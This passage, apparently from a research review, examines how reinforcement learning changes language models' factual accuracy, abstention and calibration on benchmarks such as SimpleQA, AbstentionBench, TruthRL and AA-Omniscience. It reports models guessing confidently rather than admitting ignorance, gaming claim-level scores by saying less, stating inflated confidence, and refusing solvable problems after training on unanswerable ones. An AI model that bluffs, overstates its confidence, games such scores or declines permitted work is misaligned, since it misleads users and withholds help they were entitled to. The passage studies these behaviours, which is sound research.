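Reinforcement learning can also make models state fewer falsehoods. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained ordinary models with GRPO on factual questions instead of mathematics. The models had to answer without a chain of thought and earned the usual reward for a correct answer. The researchers removed every test question that asked about a fact in the training set, so the models couldn't raise their scores by memorizing answers.

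| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2% → 46.4% | 63.5% → 69.9% | 5.4% → 4.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8% → 36.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 3.6% → 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% → 34.1% | 49.4% → 59.9% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B rose from 34.6% to 49.6%, about the same gain as a model a tenth its size. Supervised fine-tuning on the same facts helped much less, as did taking the most common of 32 answers from the model before reinforcement learning.

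The training seems to bring out facts that the models already had. For example, a model might say in 19 of 20 tries that Apollo 11 splashed down 9 days after lift-off, and give the right answer, 8, in the other. Training can make 8 its usual answer. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question before training and looked at the questions that the model got wrong when it chose its most probable tokens. Training fixed about 52% of these errors when the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the 128 samples, but only 6% to 13% when it had never appeared. With 256 tries per question, the untrained models could usually reach the same facts as the trained ones.

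The most useful training questions were those the model had never answered correctly in the 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. This fits with GRPO giving rare correct answers a large advantage. SimpleQA barely changed, probably because its facts are so obscure that most groups of sampled answers contained no correct one.

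Reasoning models also benefit from thinking before they recall something. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that four of them did 6.9% worse on average on two sets of factual questions when forced to skip their reasoning. Telling them to think step by step raised recall by 0.8%, which suggests that training on mathematics and code hadn't taught them the best way to recall facts. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) proposes that reinforcement learning teaches models to work through a hierarchy of related knowledge, whereas ordinary instruction-tuned models often try to recall the answer directly and fail.

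The effect of a reward for final answers therefore depends partly on whether the training questions are about facts.

Distilled models may lose facts for a different reason. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a mixture of facts the models already knew and facts they didn't. As a model learned the new facts, it became about 15 points less accurate on other facts it had known before. There was no such drop when the training data contained only known facts.

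The cause seems to be interference between similar names. After learning that an invented place called Bergadena is in Greece, a model started making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Even a million new facts about random codes caused almost no forgetting. A penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, much like the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, reduced forgetting from 15 points to about 2. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test reasoning models or train on long chains of thought. But distillation also trains a small model to imitate a larger one that knows more, so the same interference could well occur.

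### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

SimpleQA and PersonQA ask for one short fact, whereas people often want several paragraphs. To score a long answer, researchers have a language model split it into atomic claims, each stating a single checkable fact, and look for evidence for or against each one. The hallucination rate is then

H = hallucinated claims / claims that could be checked

A widely used checker called SAFE sends each claim to a search engine and reads the snippets in the results. This works for facts in an encyclopedia, but a snippet often leaves out the table or footnote needed to check a technical claim.

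*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) requires models to cite a source for every factual claim. Its checker opens the full sources, including PDFs, and tests whether each source exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. On more than 120 claims from answers to research questions, the checker agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time about whether the source existed and 87.9% of the time about whether it supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time about whether the source supported the claim.

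When answers are scored claim by claim, a model can improve its score by saying less. An answer with eight true claims and two false ones has a hallucination rate of 20%. If the model gives only the two claims it is surest of, the rate can fall to zero, but the reader loses six true facts. Fan and colleagues try to reduce this problem by checking five randomly chosen claims per response. This stops long answers from dominating the average, but short, safe answers still have an advantage because a random sample has the same expected error rate as the full response. A fair comparison also needs a measure of how much useful information each answer contains.

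### Rewarding true statements

If a reward for the final answer leaves false reasoning unpunished, developers can add a reward for the facts in it. Li and Ng's method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), treats each sentence of the chain of thought as a step and compares it with passages from Wikipedia. A sentence gets 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait, let me check". The total reward is

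R = (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + average sentence score

A correct response with two supported sentences, one neutral sentence and one contradicted sentence gets 1 + (1 + 1 + 0 − 1)/4 = 1.25. GRPO turns these totals into advantages as usual. FSPO then flips the advantage's sign for any sentence whose score has the opposite sign. For example, a contradicted sentence gets −1.29 in a response with an advantage of +1.29, and a supported sentence gets +0.77 in a response with an advantage of −0.77. In the Apollo example, training would make the false launch date less likely even though the final answer was right, provided the Wikipedia passages gave the true date.

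Li and Ng say that this also lets a model escape the state in which it always gives the same wrong answer. That is true only if the model's reasoning varies between responses, because identical responses still have advantages of zero, and changing the sign of zero has no effect.

They trained three small models on 2,000 factual questions that each require combining several facts, and on about 8,000 mathematics problems with the ordinary reward. For two of the models, the share of truthful or correct responses changed as follows:

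| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2% → 58.4% | 48.0% → 83.0% | 39.5% → 52.0% | 35.7% → 75.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4% → 41.1% | 36.7% → 67.1% | 12.2% → 42.0% | 33.1% → 68.3% |

The Qwen model had no cold start, so this is another case in which reinforcement learning alone didn't reduce factuality. Any training on factual questions might help, so the table doesn't show how much the sentence rewards contributed. But Li and Ng also ran ordinary GRPO on the same data with the Qwen model, and FSPO did better on both HaluEval and MATH-500. The HaluEval result needs some caution because HaluEval takes its questions from HotpotQA, which also supplied some of FSPO's training questions. Adding more factual questions beyond the first 2,000 didn't help.

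Averaging over sentences can also reward a model for writing less. FSPO's responses stayed about as long as those from ordinary GRPO, so the model doesn't seem to have learned to do this. FSPO's other limitation is that every training question needs a set of reliable passages to check responses against.

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach, adding a reward for facts in the reasoning that a knowledge source confirms. This reduced hallucination on three tests while keeping the models' reasoning ability. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) studied long answers and found that models rewarded with a claim-by-claim score learned to give less detailed or less relevant answers. Rewarding precision, detail and relevance together lowered the hallucination rate by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six tests and made the answers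 23% more detailed.

### Results with and without web search

Fan and colleagues' benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model simulates the user and asks two follow-up questions. The table shows the average of the hallucination rates for the four subjects. The programming rate is the share of whole responses with at least one invented package, function or similar item, while the other three rates use a different denominator.

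| Model | Average hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and web search | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 76.8% |

These rates are high partly because a model without web search has to cite sources from memory, and the test counts a true statement with the wrong citation as a hallucination. The rates therefore overstate how many of the claims are false.

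Reasoning helped GPT-5.2 and made little difference to DeepSeek's model. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. It also cited more sources as effort increased, so its rate didn't fall because it said less. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every effort level. As with Qwen3-32B, these comparisons measure the effect of reasoning rather than of training.

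Web search prevented most invented sources but was less effective at making claims match their sources. On research questions, it cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. Even with search, 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's contained something that the source didn't support. One reason is that the models often couldn't open PDFs from the search results, so they guessed at the details. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer also reappeared later in the conversation.

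Short questions are much easier for models with search. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, and about 3% of the test's reference answers are probably faulty, so scores have little room to improve.

The models in these tests are now several versions old, and newer ones answer more factual questions correctly. Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, Google's revised version of the test, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model's April 2026 system card. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

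Newer versions don't always do better, though. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when answering from memory. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower. OpenAI had described the same pattern in o3 a year and a half earlier.

Developers' own figures can also be hard to compare. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives each score as the maximum at any effort level. Effort can greatly affect factuality, as GPT-5.2's results on legal questions show, so a model's best score may be well above what a user gets at the default setting. Two Stanford researchers also told the magazine that the system card doesn't always explain properly how OpenAI ran its tests.

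## Whether models admit that they do not know

A model that answers more questions usually gets more of them right and more of them wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than "I don't know". An outcome reward scores a wrong answer and "I don't know" equally low, as the eight Apollo rollouts showed.

### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose a model is unsure how long the Apollo 11 mission lasted but assigns a 30% probability to 8 days. If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, answering "8 days" scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Under this scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

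A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If p is the probability that the answer is right and a wrong answer costs λ points, then

expected score for answering = p − λ(1 − p)

Abstaining still scores 0, so answering pays only if

p > λ/(1 + λ)

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. The threshold rises to 75% for a penalty of 3 points and to 90% for a penalty of 9. The model that is 30% confident in its guess should say "I don't know" under all three penalties.

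In GRPO, penalizing wrong answers has an effect only if abstentions don't receive the same penalty. GRPO standardizes rewards within each group, so giving −1 for everything except a right answer produces the same advantages as giving 0.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply this arithmetic to benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade each answer only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with some made-up details. On such tests, a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues conclude that developers who compete on these scores end up with models that present guesses as if they knew the answer.

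They propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored instead of adding more tests for hallucination. The instructions for each question would give a confidence target t, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, so a model would gain on average by answering only when its chance of being right is above t. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% target, but its formula gives 3.) If the penalty were hidden, a harsh one would favor cautious models and a mild one would favor bold models. When the instructions state the target, the same model can do well at every setting.

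The paper also explains where the falsehoods come from. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

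### Objections to blaming the benchmarks

The arithmetic is correct, and Kalai and colleagues call the proof trivial. The effect of benchmarks on models is less certain, because the paper doesn't measure how much the scoring of public tests influences what developers train. This matters less for reasoning models, since RLVR usually uses the same right-or-wrong scoring in training.

Preference training also discourages abstention. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If so, a reward model trained on their ratings will favor confident answers however benchmarks are scored, and changing the scoring rules would remove only one cause of bluffing.

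Xu and others make a more pessimistic argument, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes. They define hallucination as a mismatch between a model and a computable function that gives the true answers, and prove that no language model can avoid it on every input. Their proof rules out a model that is always right, but a model could still decline to answer when it might be wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors.

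A penalty for wrong answers can't help a model that cannot estimate how likely it is to be right. Sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out useful partial answers, such as "sometime in autumn" for a birthday. Kalai and colleagues accept that the three categories are incomplete, but consider them better than just right and wrong.

### What training does to abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others leave out essential information. For example, a dog owner says the vet prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model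 abstains. Asking for the missing detail counts as abstaining.

In the paper's best-known result, two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Both learned by imitation, so the result isn't direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

Tulu 3 provides more direct evidence because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly increased abstention. The RLVR stage, which used mathematics problems and instructions that a program could check, then reduced it. Kirichenko and colleagues found consistent results in the 70-billion-parameter version. On questions with missing details, however, abstention fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the examples included few such questions.

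When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's thinking limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, the model solved more problems, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The models often expressed doubt in the chain of thought but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models can internally recognize that a problem is unsolvable without saying so in the answer. The models therefore seem to fail partly because they don't report what they can detect. Consistent with this, Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a system prompt describing when to abstain made both kinds of model abstain more often, without significantly increasing needless abstention. They doubt that a prompt fixes the underlying weakness.

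Doubt in the chain of thought is not a reliable signal by itself. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave the judge, a small language model, the reasoning as well as the answer, it found more abstentions on questions that the model should have answered. The judge's labels matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

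### Mathematics problems with no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, ran reinforcement learning themselves and measured refusals before and after. They had OpenAI's o3-mini turn competition problems into unanswerable ones, and called the result Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). It could edit a problem in five ways:

- delete a key fact, such as how long a speech must last when the question asks for its length in words
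- make a key fact vague, for example by replacing the set {1, 2, …, 2015} with "some positive integers"
- add a condition that is impossible or unrealistic
- ask about something that the problem never mentions
- delete the question itself

Ordinary training on solvable problems reduced refusals in all four models tested, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The training used PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on a set of human-written unanswerable word problems, for example, fell from 30% to 8%.

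Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares ordinary training with this mixture. SelfAware contains unanswerable factual questions, and AMC23 contains 40 problems from a high-school competition.

| Model | SUM test problems refused | SelfAware questions refused | MATH-500 accuracy | AMC23 accuracy |
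|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |

The three larger models learned to refuse and lost little accuracy on most tests. The losses were larger on AMC23. A loss of eight points there is only about three of the 40 problems, but each score is an average over eight runs, and all four models got worse.

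One possible reason is the reward. Suppose a model can't tell whether a problem has an answer. If a share u of the training problems has none, and the model solves a share s of the others, the average reward is u for refusing and (1 − u)s for answering. At u = 10%, refusing gives a higher average reward on any type of problem the model solves less than 11% of the time. At u = 50%, refusing never gives a lower average reward than answering. Models that can't always spot an unanswerable problem will therefore learn to give up on some hard problems they could have solved.

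This fits the results from training on larger shares of unanswerable problems. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%, but the paper doesn't report how many of the lost answers were refusals. The smallest model barely learned to refuse SUM problems when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, and needed 30%.

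Some training labels were also wrong. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had edited and judged that 87% were unanswerable, as intended. Training on the rest could reward a model for refusing to answer problems it could solve. The two researchers agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the error rate is uncertain.

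The SelfAware results do not establish that what models learn from mathematics carries over to facts, because the study included no answerable factual questions. A model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. Shi and colleagues also instructed the model in every problem to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know, and counted only that exact phrase as a refusal. The results show that small models can learn to give this reply when the prompt offers it, which is easier than noticing without a reminder that a user has left something out.

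### A separate reward for abstaining

A model may also not know the answer to a question that has one. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) address this by training models with GRPO and a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

In the group of eight Apollo rollouts, the ordinary reward gives the four wrong answers and the one "I don't know" the same advantage of −0.77. With the three-level reward, the three right answers get +1.21, the wrong ones −0.94 and the abstention +0.13. If seven rollouts were wrong and one abstained, the ordinary reward would provide no training signal, but the three-level reward would give the abstention +2.65. The three-level reward still can't train a model to abstain if it never does so, because eight wrong answers all get an advantage of zero.

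Abstention gets a negative advantage only when right answers in a group outnumber wrong ones, as expected with a penalty of 1 and its 50% threshold. Wei and colleagues say that any group with at least one right answer discourages abstention, but the Apollo group shows that this isn't quite true.

They trained two small models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and also tried other rewards for abstaining. If abstaining earns a reward of r, answering has the higher expected reward when p, the probability of being correct, is above (1 + r)/2. The table gives results on CRAG for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which could consult retrieved documents.

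| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 (TruthRL) | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Training that treated abstention as a wrong answer almost eliminated abstention. Per hundred questions, TruthRL gave 3.7 fewer right answers and 20.1 fewer wrong ones than the model trained that way. Raising the reward for abstaining to +0.5 removed another 6.1 right answers but only 3.6 more wrong ones. That change is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

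Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but their score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which uses the same weights as that reward. If each abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 would score 51.6 points and TruthRL 49.2.

The risk of refusing too often is greater when the model has no documents to consult. Across four sets of factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 22.7% correctly before training, 18.6% after TruthRL, and 28.6% after training with the right-or-wrong reward. Wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9% with TruthRL and rose to 70.6% with the right-or-wrong reward. Some loss of right answers is expected under TruthRL's reward, because a model that abstains whenever it has a 40% chance of being right loses, on average, four right answers for every six wrong ones it avoids.

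Other ways of teaching abstention can make a model decline far too many questions. Wei and colleagues tested one such method, R-Tuning, for comparison. It fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions that it got wrong in all 256 tries. The R-Tuning and TruthRL models were both trained only on factual questions. On school mathematics problems from GSM8K, the R-Tuning model declined 91.3% and solved 2.4%, while the TruthRL model declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

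### Three hallucination rates for the same answers

Once models can abstain, a hallucination rate depends heavily on its denominator. Suppose two models each answer the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong | 30 | 36 |
| Abstained | 30 | 4 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 30% | 36% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 43% | 37.5% |
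| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 90% |

Model A hallucinates less by the first and third measures, and Model B by the second. Wrong answers as a share of all questions show how often users will get a false answer. As a share of attempts, they show how far users can trust an answer when they get one. As a share of questions not answered correctly, they show how often a model without the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer.

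Measuring wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't get right can make a knowledgeable model look bad. A model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong has a rate of 100%. The choice of denominator also changes how large the difference between two models looks. On PersonQA, o3 answered 33% of all questions wrong, about twice o1's share. Among the questions each model didn't get right, o3 gave wrong answers to 80%, compared with 30% for o1.

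Subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer avoids the choice of denominator, but it requires deciding how bad a wrong answer is. With a penalty of 1, Model B scores 24 points and Model A scores 10. The models tie at a penalty of 3.3, which corresponds to answering only when confidence is above 77%. Model A is the better choice where wrong answers deserve a larger penalty than that.

### Current models on AA-Omniscience

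The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis uses both kinds of score. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's original test of 6,000 questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong.

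Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't say how much better. If c answers are right, p partly right and i wrong, and the model abstains on a questions, then

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The net score uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so it rewards answering when a model is more than 50% confident. The hallucination rate uses the same denominator as the calculation that gave Model B 90%.

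When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth with a score of 0. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. GPT-5 at high effort got more questions right than Claude 4.1 Opus (39% against 36%), but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to its models' low hallucination rates, and the strong results of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy.

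Scores have since risen a lot. On a later leaderboard for the same version, Artificial Analysis listed a top accuracy of 57%, for GPT-5.5. In October 2026, the company released a new version without the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, both the highest of any model.

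The gap between those two figures means that Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. Even this model, the best-scoring one, gives a wrong answer to about 57% of the questions it doesn't get right.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It answered at most 4% of all the test questions wrongly, no more than a third of Fable 5.2's share. It also gave fewer correct answers, either because it has less knowledge or because it withholds more answers that it could get right. Its net score is below the top three, so it answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly. Its result shows that a strong current model can usually admit that it doesn't know an answer when the prompt invites it to, regardless of how RLVR affected the models of 2025.

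A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, ranks third with a rate of 8%, and an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed a 1-billion-parameter model with a rate of 1%.

The rate can also discourage right answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's overall ranking of models gives a 10% weight to accuracy on this test and a 5% weight to one minus the hallucination rate. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions, close to Fable 5.2's results, has a hallucination rate of 57%, because it gave wrong answers to 12 of the 21 questions it did not get right. If it replaces one abstention with a right answer, the rate rises to 60% (12 out of 20), and the test contributes slightly less to its overall score, 10.00 points instead of 10.04.

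## Whether stated confidence matches the rate of being right

When a model says "I don't know", the user learns only that its confidence was too low to answer. A stated percentage is more useful, because the user can act on an answer given at 95% confidence and look up one given at 60%. This works only if about 95% of the answers given at 95% confidence are right, and about 60% of those given at 60%. Studies of how reinforcement learning affects this match between confidence and accuracy seem to contradict each other, partly because they measure confidence in different ways.

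### Three ways to read a model's confidence

The first reading uses the probabilities that a model computes as it writes. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole text:

confidence = π(y₁) × π(y₂) × … × π(y_n)

This product shrinks quickly with length. A response of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, has a probability of about 0.00004, so a usable figure has to average over the tokens or cover only the final answer. Companies often keep token probabilities private. These probabilities also measure how likely the text is, rather than how likely the answer is to be right, as Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. For example, "8 days" and "eight days" are the same answer, but the model splits the probability between them.

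Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which works with any model and takes almost no extra compute. But the model generates this number as text, like the rest of its answer, and the numbers vary little. In tests by Fan, Gao and colleagues, a model's stated confidence clustered around a few values, which were the same for right and wrong answers. This was true before any reinforcement learning, and GRPO didn't change it.

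Agreement among samples, which served as confidence in the CARE-RFT experiments, is the most expensive reading because it takes several answers to each question.

Agreement between runs, token probability and stated confidence can give different figures for the same model on the same question. Suppose that in six runs out of ten, a model concludes that Apollo 11 splashed down after 8 days, and in the other four it concludes 9 days. Measured by agreement, its confidence in "8" is 60%. Within each run, once the chain of thought has reached a number, the model writes that number with a probability close to 100%. It then adds that it is 90% sure, because people often write something like that after an answer.

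The right confidence level also depends on when the model is asked. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates how often the model will solve the question, from confidence after reasoning, which estimates whether this particular answer is right. In the Apollo example, the model should report 60% before reasoning. After reasoning, a model that could recognize its own mistakes would report high confidence in the six correct runs and low confidence in the other four.

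### Four measures on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and states its confidence each time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 50% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group and weights it by the number of answers, n_b, out of N:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

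Here it is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.16.

Positive calibration error (PCE), which Ma and colleagues report alongside ECE, counts only the groups in which confidence is higher than accuracy:

PCE = Σ (n_b/N₊) × (confidence_b − accuracy_b)

where N₊ is the number of answers in those groups. The 90% and 70% groups give (4 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.20)/8 = 0.175. The formula in the paper divides by all N answers, which would give 0.14 and could never exceed ECE. Many of the paper's PCE values are higher than the matching ECE, so its calculation probably divides by N₊.

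The Brier score compares each confidence p_i with the outcome c_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − c_i)²

A right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. The ten answers add up to 2.52, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.252. Lower is better, so this is slightly worse than the 0.25 a model would get by saying 50% every time.

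AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. It compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × ties) / all pairs

Pairing each of six right answers with each of four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 11 pairs and ties in 8. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (11 + 4)/24 = 0.625. An AUROC of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

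One of these measures can improve while another gets worse. If the model's stated confidence had been 60% for all ten answers, its ECE would be 0 and its Brier score would improve to 0.24, but its AUROC would drop to 0.5. A user would learn the model's overall accuracy but not which answers to check.

### Better calibration without better self-knowledge

ECE has another weakness that matters for reinforcement learning, because the training raises accuracy. Consider a model that always says 95%.

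| | 60% of answers right | 80% of answers right |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| PCE | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average confidence in wrong answers | 95% | 95% |

The model's ECE falls by more than half, though the model is as confident in its wrong answers as before. Ma and colleagues use PCE because ECE can fall simply as accuracy improves, but PCE falls by the same amount here, so it doesn't solve the problem. Only AUROC and the average confidence in wrong answers show that the model has learned nothing about when it is wrong.

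### One model before and after GRPO

The most direct evidence of how RLVR affects confidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. Over about 120 steps, the model's average confidence, measured from its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance in confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

The table averages the results over five sets of mathematics problems. Two of these averages differ slightly from those printed in the paper, which don't match the paper's own results for the individual sets.

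| Confidence reading | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.263 | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.776 → 0.749 |
| Stated number | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.426 → 0.363 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

Training made the model more overconfident by one measure and better calibrated by another. With token probabilities, ECE fell but PCE rose, so calibration worsened in the overconfident groups and improved for the other answers. With stated confidence, both errors fell, much as they do for the model that always gives 95% confidence. Accuracy rose by 11 points but ECE fell by only about 6, which suggests that stated confidence also rose by around 5 points. AUROC fell almost to 0.5, so after training the model's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

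The confidence curve, which rises from 0.88 to 0.98, and the paper's calibration figures can't describe the same values on the same answers. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The trained model solved 42.5% of the AIME 2024 problems, so an average confidence of 98% on them would mean an ECE of at least 0.55, but the paper reports 0.370. The upward trend in confidence fits the fall in entropy that other studies have measured, but the curve doesn't show how overconfident the model was on these problems.

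The results on other tasks and models are mixed. On three sets of programming problems, GRPO raised PCE but also raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.13, so confidence better predicted which programs worked. Ma and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, and ECE fell in nine of ten comparisons. They don't report PCE or AUROC for those models, so higher accuracy could explain the drop in ECE.

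All the Qwen3 models in these experiments had their thinking mode switched off. The training also limited Qwen3-8B to 3,000 tokens per response and used no KL penalty. In the CARE-RFT experiments, a KL penalty did much to protect calibration. The results are good evidence about GRPO on short mathematical solutions, but they don't show what happens when a model reasons at length before it states its confidence.

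### When outcomes are random

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found a different source of overconfidence in GRPO's formula for the advantage. They trained models to predict events that are partly random, such as the results of biological experiments. The model states a probability q that the event will happen, and the reward is log q if it happens and log(1 − q) if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the average reward is

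p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This is highest when q = p, so the reward favours honesty. But GRPO's division by the standard deviation undoes this.

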